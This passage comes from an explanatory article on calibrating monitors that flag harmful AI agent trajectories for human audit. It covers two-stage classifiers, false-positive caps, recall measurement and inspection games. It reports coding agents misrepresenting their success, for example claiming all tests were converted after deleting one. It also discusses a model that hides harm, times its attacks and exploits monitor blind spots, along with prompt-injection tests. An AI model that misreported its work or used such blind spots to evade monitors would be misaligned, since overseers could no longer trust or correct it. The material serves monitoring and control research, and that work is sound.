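Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people examine one larger decision more closely than a stream of small ones. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. The high approval rate is partly justified, because most permission requests are harmless. Still, the difference is a reason to send reviewers a whole trajectory with its flags grouped together.

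Among flagged sessions from May and June 2026, a model graded 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions as involving serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Two-stage monitors

A company can protect its reviewers' time with a two-stage monitor, in which a second, more accurate model checks what the first one flags.

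In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a classifier with two stages. The first stage answers yes or no, in a single token, to whether an action should be blocked, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade them to approve something.

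| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. A first-stage flag multiplies the odds of danger by about 11, and confirmation by the second stage multiplies them by another 19, for a combined likelihood ratio of about 208.

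The miss rates in the middle column are uncertain because they come from only 52 actions. A rate of 17% fits 9 misses. The first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't fit any whole number, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%, so it may be an average over several runs. For 9 misses out of 52, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

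Here m is the observed miss rate, n is 52 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 9% to 30%, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The same formula gives a much narrower interval for the false positive rate, about 0.3% to 0.5%, because there were 10,000 ordinary actions to test.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things that people do, its real miss rate is higher than the estimate.

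In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. More reasoning about the same text may not fix such errors, but a reviewer who can ask the user might do better.

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was not a suitable replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users review important changes themselves. This advice is consistent with the tester study, which measured how people approve commands in practice. Auto mode also saves the user's attention for unusual cases, because a blocked agent first tries another approach and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

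Suppose a second model costs the invented company ten cents per trajectory. Lowering the first threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 would send that model about 9,000 more trajectories a day, including two more of the ten daily harms, at a cost of $900 a day. Reviewers would then read the 200 trajectories that the second model scored as most suspicious. The lower threshold would not add to their work, and they would see the extra harms if the second model ranked them among those 200.

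### Agreement between AI and radiologists

Radiology has a developed theory of such pairs. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that screens mammograms before a radiologist does. In a rule-out system, the AI clears every case below its threshold and the radiologist decides the rest, so a case counts as positive only if both call it positive. In a rule-in system, a positive result from the AI is enough for the case to count as positive. The company's monitor and reviewers form a rule-out system.

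Mastrianni and colleagues proved, for several common models of how two scores can be related, that a rule-out pair performs better when the AI and the radiologist agree more on diseased cases and less on healthy ones. The AI then rarely clears a cancer the radiologist would have found, and the two remove each other's false alarms. For rule-in systems, agreement has the opposite effect on both kinds of cases.

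They tested the theory on three sets of mammograms. In one, from Emory University, the radiologists had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 23%. When the AI used a threshold with 85% recall and a 50% false positive rate, the pair's recall was 70% and its false positive rate was 12%. If their errors had been independent, the pair's recall would have been only 65%. The scores were moderately correlated for cancers (0.40) but hardly at all for healthy images (0.09). This pattern is favourable because it raises the pair's recall while barely raising its false positive rate.

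The second set, from Stockholm, had a stronger correlation for cancers, 0.67. A threshold at which the AI cleared half of the healthy cases removed much of the radiologists' work and lowered their recall of cancers by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of four groups of women, sorted by breast density. In the largest group, the radiologists' false positive rate fell from 11% to about 6%.

The third set had 150 Dutch mammograms, and the analysis used a radiologist of roughly average skill. The radiologist and the AI together did better than the radiologist alone, but the AI alone did best, so a human check does not always improve a good detector.

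These results are all recalculated from old readings, on the assumption that radiologists would keep the same personal threshold after the AI removed the easy negatives. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely. Cancers would be more common among the remaining cases, so radiologists would probably report more of them and also raise more false alarms. By the same reasoning, a company can't predict its reviewers' detection rate on a filtered queue from their performance on unfiltered traffic.

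### Sending cases where a second opinion helps

The second opinion can also be worse than the first. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe that needs little compute and can pass cases to a larger language model, called the expert. Earlier systems passed on the cases the probe was least sure about, but the expert may be wrong about those too, and the probe can be confidently wrong about others. In one example, the probe rated a conversation about slashing a car's tyres as low risk, so a system based on uncertainty did not pass it to the expert, which would have classified it correctly.

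Pona and colleagues instead trained a second probe to predict how much the expert would help:

value of delegating = probability the expert gives the correct answer − probability the probe gives it

The system sends a case to the expert when this predicted value exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold on separate calibration data so that, with 90% confidence, the share of cases going to the expert stays within a budget. This guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data. In 500 random splits with a budget of 30%, the system exceeded the budget 3% of the time with a strong expert and 4% with a weak one.

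They tested the system on four datasets in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. With a strong expert and a budget that let it send up to 35% of cases, the system was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing cases by uncertainty. With an expert that was worse than the probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points. The system found the few cases where the weak expert helped and stopped sending cases at about 35%, even when it was allowed to send 80%. Systems that always used their whole budget and accepted the expert's answer got worse as the budget grew, until they were only as good as the expert.

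The company's budget of 0.2% is far smaller than any in these tests, and its unread flags prevent nothing, so even a mediocre reviewer is better than none. This would change if the monitor blocked trajectories automatically and reviewers could release them. If the monitor were right about 95% of the trajectories it blocked, and rushed reviewers judged only 85% of them correctly, letting the reviewers decide would triple the number of errors.

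## Testing whether the threshold holds in use

So far, the invented company has known its monitor's exact false positive rate and recall at every threshold. A real company has to estimate both from examples. The false positive rate is fairly easy to estimate because harmless trajectories are plentiful, but recall is much harder because harmful trajectories are rare and the company never sees most of the ones its monitor misses.

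A threshold that keeps false positives under a cap in a sample can still exceed it in deployment. The sample may have contained unusually few false positives by chance, or the deployment traffic may differ from the sample or change later. The company may also have measured the false positive rate per action when it needed the rate per trajectory, which is higher because each action in a trajectory can trigger a false alarm.

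### How many harmless examples a cap requires

Suppose the company wants to cap the false positive rate at 1%. It scores a calibration set of 1,000 harmless trajectories, which it uses to set the threshold and keeps separate from training and final testing. It puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so the monitor flags exactly 1% of the set. There is then about a 46% chance that the true false positive rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 1.56%.

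To be more confident, the company has to choose a higher threshold. The highest one it can take from the calibration set is the top score in the set, flagging only trajectories that score above it. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless trajectories exceed, where α is the cap. The top calibration score breaks the cap only if it is below t, which means that all m calibration scores are below t. Each one is below t with probability 1 − α, so if the trajectories are independent, the chance of this is

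(1 − α)^m

For the cap to hold with confidence 1 − δ, this chance must be at most δ, which gives

m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the company needs at least 59 harmless items for a 5% cap on the false positive rate, 299 for a 1% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. A 0.19% cap, which matches its audit budget, would take 1,576. For small caps, the number is roughly 3 ÷ α, where α is the cap.

### Choosing a threshold from the ranked scores

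With only the minimum number of items, the threshold is usually much stricter than it needs to be. A larger calibration set lets the company use a lower-ranked score. Tong, Feng and Li published a procedure for this in 2018, in work on Neyman-Pearson classification. In the version that Gao uses for AI agents, the steps are:

1. Fix the monitor, the cap α and the confidence 1 − δ.
2. Score m independent harmless units that played no part in training. If a unit contains several chances to raise an alarm, keep only its highest score.
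3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. For each rank r, calculate the chance that using the r-th highest score as the threshold would break the cap.
5. Choose the largest r for which this chance is at most δ, and flag only scores strictly above that one. If even the top score fails, set no threshold.

The calculation in step 4 extends the earlier argument. The r-th highest score is below t only if fewer than r of the m items are above t. The number above t follows a binomial distribution, so the chance is

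sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. With r = 1, this is (1 − α)^m again. The procedure works for scores with any distribution, not just bell curves.

For a 1% cap at 95% confidence, the company would get:

| Harmless items | Rank of the threshold | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% | 61% |
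| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% | 73% |
| 100,000 | about 950th | 0.95% | 74% |

Without uncertainty, a 1% cap would give a recall of 75%. A small calibration set therefore lowers the company's recall by up to 14 percentage points, and using 10,000 items avoids most of that loss.

Checking that 2,995 trajectories are harmless would take all of the company's reviewers 15 days. But when harm is this rare, the company can use randomly chosen traffic without checking it. There is about a 26% chance that 2,995 random trajectories include a harmful one. If one is included, its high score can only raise the threshold, so the cap still holds, but the monitor's recall falls slightly.

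### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the average false positive rate, over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, within the cap. The company picks the lowest threshold for which

(calibration items flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of harmless calibration items. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next trajectory as though it were a false alarm. This method needs only 19 items for a 5% cap, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third as many as the ranking procedure.

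With 1,000 items and a 1% cap, the rule allows nine flags, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which has a 46% chance of breaking the cap. An average guarantee suits someone calibrating hundreds of monitors, but a company with one monitor would probably want the stronger guarantee.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that score a language model's output as the model writes it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They calibrate the threshold on whole outputs, so the cap applies to the chance of at least one false alarm in an output. They compared this with e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate model for each step and accumulates evidence across steps.

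In one experiment, the monitor looked for mistakes in step-by-step solutions to maths problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by the small model Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. Other experiments used harmful replies and conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their targets, but one version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier on the maths problems, about halfway through the solution.

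A guarantee on false alarms doesn't make a monitor good at catching harm. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of this research, conformal risk control caught about 99.5% of harmful replies in the FineHarm dataset, with a 20% target for false alarms. The score came from a classifier trained on the same kind of data. For the conversations, the score came from a general guard model, and the method caught only 32% of the harmful ones, while e-valuator caught 54%.

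Schirmer and colleagues also used the method to cap the miss rate, which e-valuator can't do. The same formulas apply, but the calibration items must be harmful. The company would need at least 29 harmful trajectories to show with 95% confidence that its monitor misses at most 10% of harms. It finds that many in about six days, but only among trajectories the monitor has already flagged, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate. On the company's curves, missing only 10% of harms would also take about 4,300 flags a day.

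### Gao's test of alarms for AI agents

Gao tested whether monitors that rank cases well also work as alarms in four settings: spotting high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result, and whether a web agent will fail its task. In each, Gao compared a monitor that reads text, a probe that reads activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. Gao set thresholds for caps of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and decided in advance that a useful alarm should catch at least 80% of positive cases at both caps.

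These are the results for the joint monitors:

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | FPR, 5% cap | Recall, 5% cap | FPR, 10% cap | Recall, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 58% |
| Web agent failures | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

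None reached 80%. Reading activations still helped in the first two settings. For high-stakes requests at the 5% cap, the joint monitor caught 64% of cases, compared with 38% for the text monitor.

In the refusal test, the procedure's safety margin reduced the share of refusals the probe caught from 81% to 78%. Without the margin, the threshold would have been at the 10% point of the calibration scores, and the probe's false positive rate would have been 11.4%, over the cap. These results slightly overstate performance, because 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor caught 71% of refusals at the 5% cap and 77% at the 10% cap.

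The worst results came from the malicious instructions. The agent, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, tried each case up to ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt, and a detection if it flagged any harmful one. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At the 5% cap it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt, and at the 10% cap it caught four. Its AUROC reflected how well it ranked attempts overall, but an attempt was flagged only if it outscored all but one of the 100 calibration cases.

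The three main monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% cap. Their false positive rates on the 75 test cases with a harmless attempt were 18.7% for the probe and 20% for the other two. The calibration set was large enough for the procedure to put an upper limit of 8.9% on the true rate. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only about 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, which evidently differed in ways that affected the scores. Adding more calibration cases from the old tasks would not have fixed this.

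The false alarms may also fall mostly on one group of users. At the 5% cap, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging app Slack. Its false positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

The web agent setting had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to cap the false positive rate at 10% or the 59 needed to cap it at 5%. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor flagged nothing. Its false positive rate was 0% as a result, but Gao reports this as a failure to set a threshold.

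These tests are small. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with harmful attempts and got 38. The results also depend on using ten attempts per case. With one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 36% of harmful cases at the 5% cap, compared with 5% of them with ten attempts, although there were only 14 harmful cases in the one-attempt test. The study shows that a monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

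How much a missing certificate matters also depends on what the monitor does. A company shouldn't turn on a monitor that blocks people's work without knowing how often it will be wrong. The invented company's monitor only fills an audit queue, so the company can audit the 200 highest scores without any guarantee about the false positive rate.

### Extrapolating to rates nobody has measured

Gao sets thresholds only where there are enough calibration scores and refuses to extrapolate beyond them. Staley, Bhatt and Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, take the opposite approach in their 2026 post *Logit ROCs*. They model recall and the false positive rate as a straight line on a logit scale:

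logit(recall) = a + b × logit(FPR)

where logit(p) is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Someone who has measured recall at false positive rates of 1% and 10% can draw a line through the two points and read off an estimate at 0.1%, without collecting thousands more harmless examples.

The invented company's curves show how this can go wrong:

| FPR | True recall | Recall from a line through the 1% and 10% points |
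|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 96% |
| 2.5% | 85% | 87% |
| 1% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 6% |

Between 1% and 10%, the line is off by at most two percentage points, and it would take roughly 2,000 harmful examples to detect the difference. At 0.1% it is off by 16 points. The company's scores follow bell curves, which give a straight line on a scale based on the normal distribution instead. Real scores might fit either scale or neither, and data from the middle of the curve isn't enough to tell which.

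Extrapolation is most useful to researchers who have a few hundred harmless test trajectories and want a rough comparison of monitors at low false positive rates. A company with 100,000 trajectories a day has little reason to extrapolate the false positive rate, because it can measure the rate directly by counting.

### Why random audits can't measure recall

To measure recall, the company could audit a random sample of the trajectories its monitor didn't flag. Suppose it spends 20 of its 200 daily audits this way. At the threshold of 2.89, about 99,800 trajectories a day go unflagged, and 4.6 of them are harmful. Each random audit has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding a harmful one, so the company would find one in about three years, at a cost of around $1.1 million.

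Finding one missed harm wouldn't be enough to estimate the number of misses well either. An estimate accurate to within 40% would require finding about 25 of them, which would take 75 years.

Even if the company found no harm in 7,300 random audits over a year, it could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 41 harms a day. Its reviewers find 5.4 a day, so recall could still be as low as 12%.

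Random audits work much better for common problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by announcing that it had converted all the tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. At that rate, 20 random audits a day would find a case every two or three days.

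The company can also use its extra audits on trajectories that score just below the threshold. About 430 trajectories a day score between 2.5 and 2.89, and about 1.5 of them are harmful. Auditing 20 of the 430 each day would find a missed harm about every two weeks. This would show whether the threshold is too high, but it would miss the most worrying failures, harms that the monitor scores as ordinary.

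### Planted test cases

The usual alternative is to make harmful trajectories on purpose and run them through the monitor. The company knows that each one is harmful, so it can measure recall without audits. With 200 planted cases, it could measure a recall of 54% to within about seven percentage points.

This measures recall on planted cases, which may be easier to catch than real ones. People tend to plant the kinds of harm they have already thought of, and they probably thought of the same kinds when they built the monitor. If planted cases had an average score of 3.5 on the company's scale, compared with 3 for real harms, the company would measure a recall of 73% when the true figure was 54%. Planting more cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

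Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed a much larger share of real dangerous actions than of synthetic data leaks, although the two sets contained different kinds of harm. Synthetic examples also have limits when used to train monitors. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

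A company can partly check for this problem by setting the threshold on one family of attacks and measuring recall on another that the monitor's developers never saw. A commenter on *building black box scheming monitors*, a post about detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, suggested a similar test, and the team agreed to add it. If recall is much lower on the unseen family, it will probably drop on real harms too. The company should also turn every real harm it finds into a test case, especially those reported by users or found by accident.

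### Recalibrating after a model update

A threshold can also stop working because the company changes the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, update, monitoring task, layer and training run.

Updates that only compressed the model, by storing its weights or activations less precisely, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of combinations. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused a drop of that size in 43% of combinations, or 54% if the model had been compressed first. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

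The damage varied by task. These are median changes over all the updates, including the harmless ones:

| What the probe detects | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR | Change in recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10 points | −9 points |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −12 points | −7 points |
| Personal data | −0.089 | −7 points | −14 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −3 points | −2 points |

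For high-stakes requests, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 points, while AUROC fell by an amount most people would ignore. This comparison holds the false positive rate fixed. A company that kept its old threshold could also have more false alarms, but Duan does not report the false positive rate at the old threshold.

The damage was usually repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, worked out how to convert the new activations into the old form, and gave the converted activations to the old probe. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 were damaged, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but the probes for personal data returned almost to their original AUROC. The company would still have to reset the threshold.

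A model update can change what the agent writes and does, so thresholds need checking even for monitors that read text rather than the model's activations.

The company can detect only some of these changes from the number of flags. If an update raised all harmless scores by 0.3, daily flags would rise from 200 to about 480, and the company would notice. If it lowered only the harmful scores by 0.3, recall would fall from 54% to 42%, but the monitor would raise just one fewer flag a day. The company should therefore rerun its planted cases after every update, even if the number of flags looks normal.

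Recalibrating the false positive rate takes little effort. The 2,995 trajectories needed for a 0.1% cap arrive in about 43 minutes, although spreading the sample over a week is better because Monday morning's traffic may not resemble Saturday night's. Each calibration at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of failing, so with 20 updates a year, the company should expect up to one failure a year. To be 95% confident that all 20 hold, it can set δ to 0.25% each time, which only doubles the minimum sample to 5,989.

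### Learning from the audits

A company could adjust the threshold after every audit instead of recalibrating from time to time. But the company learns whether a trajectory was harmful only if someone audits it. If only flagged trajectories are audited, the company never finds out which harmful ones the monitor missed.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, solve this with random spot checks. In their simplest method, people audit everything the monitor flags, plus each unflagged item with a small probability γ. The company chooses μ, the share of harms it is willing to miss, and a step size η. The threshold then moves only when an audit finds harm:

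- If the monitor had flagged the harm, the threshold rises by η × μ.
- If a spot check found the harm, the threshold falls by η × (1 − γ − μ) ÷ γ.

The second step is much larger because each harm found by a spot check stands for about 1 ÷ γ harms like it. The steps balance when the share of missed harms is close to μ. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is at most

(1 ÷ η + 1 ÷ γ) ÷ number of harms

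This holds even if the traffic changes or an attacker adapts to the audits, which neither conformal risk control nor the ranking procedure can guarantee. But it assumes that audits are always correct.

For the company, though, the guarantee is nearly useless. With 20 spot checks a day, 1 ÷ γ is about 5,000. At 10 harms a day, that term alone would take almost 14 years to fall below ten percentage points. If the company accepted its current miss rate of 46%, each flagged harm would raise the threshold by about half a step, and once every three years a spot check would lower it by about 2,700 steps. Gibbs and colleagues warn that their guarantees can be weak when errors are rare, and propose a different error measure for such cases.

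The method is better suited to problems that occur more often. If 2% of the company's trajectories, or 2,000 a day, misrepresented their success, the same term would fall below ten points in 25 days. But the method controls the share of misses, not the number of audits, and catching even half of those cases would take far more than 200 audits a day.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) identifies a similar drawback in systems that release a model's outputs automatically and detect errors only in the released outputs. Such a system can measure how risky a new kind of output is only by releasing some of it, so it lets through some of the errors it is meant to prevent.

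## Where AI control research and detection theory disagree

AI control researchers usually fix the share of items that humans can audit, often at 1% to 5%, and compare monitors by how much harm they catch within that limit. Pramod and colleagues trace the practice to a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which humans could review 2% of trajectories. Detection theory, the statistics behind the expected-cost and Neyman-Pearson rules, more often starts from a base rate and the costs assigned to misses and false alarms.

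Under both approaches, humans audit the highest scores first, so the dispute is mainly about how far down the list to audit. Part of it comes from different assumptions about, for example, whether an AI system would time its harmful actions. The rest is about method and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Whether the base rate is any use

The expected-cost threshold of 2.04 relies on a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A bank can estimate the base rate of fraud because thousands of people commit fraud independently, so last month's total is a fair guide to this month's. Control researchers assume that an AI system may choose when to cause harm. All of a company's agents may run on one model, and if that model behaves well until a certain opportunity comes up, a year of harmless records is weak evidence about what it will do then.

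That is a good reason to distrust a measured rate, but the company can still estimate the probability that its model is trying to cause harm. Suppose it estimates 1%, and expects that such a model would make 1,000 of the day's 100,000 trajectories harmful. The average is still 10 harmful trajectories a day, so the best threshold is still 2.04 if the company judges each score by itself.

The difference appears after the first catch. If only a malicious model would have produced that trajectory, the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the best threshold falls to 0.50, which flags 31% of all traffic. If the harms had come from unrelated users, the same catch would have given the company almost no information about the next trajectory.

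A cap on false positives avoids the problem because it can be set without a base rate, but deciding how many reviewers to hire requires at least a rough estimate of how likely harm is. If the invented company could hire as many reviewers as it wanted and still chose a threshold of 2.89, it would be acting, given its costs, as though only 1 trajectory in 130,000 were harmful.

### Planning for the worst base rate

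Someone who refuses to name a base rate can use a minimax rule, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. Here the result is the regret, meaning the loss compared with making the right decision every time. The formula behind the lines of equal cost gives the expected regret per trajectory. It is a weighted average of (1 − recall) × c_FN and FPR × c_FP, with weights that depend on the base rate, so the worst base rate puts all the weight on whichever is larger. Lowering the threshold shrinks the first and increases the second. The worst case is therefore smallest where the two are equal:

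(1 − recall) × c_FN = FPR × c_FP

For the company, a miss costs 1,999 times as much as a false alarm, so the monitor's miss rate has to be 1/1,999 of its false positive rate. That happens at a threshold of about −0.4, where the monitor flags 66% of harmless trajectories and misses 0.03% of harmful ones. The expected regret is then about $33 per trajectory at any base rate.

At the company's actual base rate, this threshold would cost $3.3 million a day, more than three times the cost of auditing nothing. It would be the cheapest threshold only if about 13% of trajectories were harmful, which few people believe about their own traffic. A more reasonable version of the rule considers only plausible base rates. If the company is sure that at most 1 trajectory in 1,000 is harmful, the minimax threshold is 1.27, which is the expected-cost threshold for the highest rate it considers possible. That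 threshold still produces about 10,200 flags a day.

A worst-case rule therefore needs a budget constraint. With only 200 audits, the best worst-case protection is to catch the largest share of harm those audits allow. For a single monitor, that means a threshold of 2.89, the same as the audit-budget rule gives.

Worst-case reasoning can still change where the audits go. Suppose the company's agents do two kinds of task, each making up half of the traffic. Harmful scores average 3 on coding tasks, as before, but only 2 on research tasks, where the monitor is weaker. The company can set a separate threshold for each:

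| Aim | Audits, coding | Audits, research | Recall, coding | Recall, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the most if harm is spread evenly | 125 | 75 | 57% | 17% |
| Make the lower recall as high as possible | 7 | 193 | 25% | 25% |

If harm is spread evenly, the first plan catches 3.7 harms a day and the second 2.5. If all ten harms are in research tasks, the first plan catches 1.7 and the second still catches 2.5. The second plan protects against this worst case, but it catches about 1.2 fewer harms a day when harm is spread evenly.

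The argument for protecting against the worst case is strongest when a system knows where the monitor is weak and can choose its tasks. But real opponents rarely want exactly what hurts the defender most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) calls the worst-case assumption "overly pessimistic in practice" for this reason. An attacker who wants something valuable from the coding tasks won't switch to research tasks just because the monitor is weaker there.

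### A conventional cap or a calculated one

A researcher who tests a monitor doesn't know how many reviewers its future users will have. A conventional cap lets different teams compare results, and a monitor that does well at 1%, 2% and 5% will probably be useful to many of those users. The convention is harder to defend when the result depends on which cap the researcher picked.

In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, for example, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 to find deliberately hidden flaws in computer programs. Some of the flawed programs came from older models and some from Sonnet 5. On 54 problems with verified flaws, with false alarms capped at 2% of honest human-written programs, Sonnet 5 caught 78% of the older models' flaws and 61% of its own. That gap of 17 percentage points widened to 19 at a 1% cap. At a 5% cap it was only 8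 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The choice of harmless examples also mattered. When Debsarkar and Nahata set the threshold using honest programs that Sonnet 5 had written, the monitor caught 83% and 74%. The original threshold depended on the two highest-scoring of 99 human-written programs, so one unusual program could have changed it.

A cap can also change which monitor looks best. Suppose a vendor offers the company a second monitor. It gives very high scores to 60% of harmful trajectories, but can't tell the other 40% from harmless ones:

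| False positive rate | Recall, current monitor | Recall, second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 54% | 60% |
| 1% | 75% | 60% |
| 5% | 91% | 62% |

The second monitor catches more than the current one at 0.19%, the highest rate the company's audit capacity can support, although the current monitor does better at 1% and 5%.

Pramod and colleagues agree that review capacity should determine the cap in deployment. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators that use AI to flag violations by firms. When the people reviewing the flags are short of time, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the AI looks for violations. Partial investment in AI monitoring can then overload the reviewers instead of deterring violations.

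### What one catch is worth

The expected-cost calculation treats each harm separately, so catching one prevents $100,000 of damage and has no effect on the others. Control researchers often consider cases where catching one harm also prevents all the later ones, because a company that finds its model deliberately causing harm can shut it down.

Suppose one catch does end the danger. At a recall of 54%, a single harmful attempt escapes with a probability of 46%. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that all of them escape is

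(1 − recall)^10 = 0.46^10

or about 0.04%. A monitor that misses almost half of all harms would still catch this model on its first day with near certainty. The average number of harms before the first catch is

(1 − recall) ÷ recall

which is 0.85 here. The model would cause about $85,000 of damage in total, compared with about $460,000 every day if the harms came from unrelated sources.

This also weakens the case for hiring more auditors. Raising recall from 54% to 83% would take about 1,890 more audits and cost $94,500 a day. If the harms are unrelated, those audits would prevent about $290,000 of damage a day. If one catch ends the danger, they would lower the average number of harms before the first catch from 0.85 to 0.20, which saves $65,000 once. But the company would have to pay for the extra audits every day, including the days before the model tried anything.

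The figure of 0.04% depends heavily on independence, though. The ten attempts come from the same model and face the same monitor, so whatever hides the first may hide the rest. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor can't recognise the kind of harm this model causes, and that otherwise it catches 60% of attempts. Average recall is still 54%. But the chance that all ten attempts escape is now

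0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^10

or about 10%, more than 200 times as high. A hundred attempts would lower it hardly at all, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the blind spot. The second monitor in the table would be worse still. If a model caused only the kind of harm that this monitor can't see, ten attempts would nearly always escape, despite the higher recall at the company's cap.

Monitors do have blind spots of this kind. The whole-conversation monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested did well on decomposition attacks but performed close to chance on injections. The monitor that Debsarkar and Nahata tested caught different shares of flaws depending on which model wrote them, and a company's agents may all run on the same model. The company should measure recall separately for each kind of harm and each model before relying on repeated chances to catch a model.

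The argument also fails when a single missed attempt does irreversible damage, because there may be no second attempt to catch. The chance of disaster is then 46%. Lowering that chance to 1% would take a threshold of 0.67 and about 25,000 audits a day, 125 times the company's capacity. The company might do better to keep its agents away from anything that could cause such damage.

Detection theory can model a game that ends when the violator is first caught or one that continues. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. Its game ends at the first catch because a known violator then comes under much tighter surveillance, but the paper also describes earlier models in which the game continues. Dritsoula and colleagues count the attacks a detected attacker can no longer make as a loss to the attacker and an equal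 gain to the defender.

The company can add this gain to the cost of a miss. If one catch ends the danger, catching an attempt now prevents $100,000 of damage and, on average, another $85,000 from later attempts, so each catch is worth almost twice as much. Extra audits are still a poor investment because such a model makes only about two attempts before the company stops it, which leaves much less harm to prevent.

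### Why inspectors randomise

One branch of detection theory assumes a strategic opponent, as control research does. It grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, when governments wanted ways to check that other countries were keeping to a treaty. Its basic model is an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules.

Suppose the company has no monitor and must decide whether to audit a task, while an AI system decides whether to cause harm during it. The system gains 1 unit if it succeeds and loses 4 if an audit catches it. These units are invented, and they needn't be dollars because the game never compares one side's payoff with the other's. Each cell gives the company's payoff first:

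| | System behaves | System causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | −$50, 0 | −$50, −4 |
| Company doesn't audit | $0, 0 | −$100,000, +1 |

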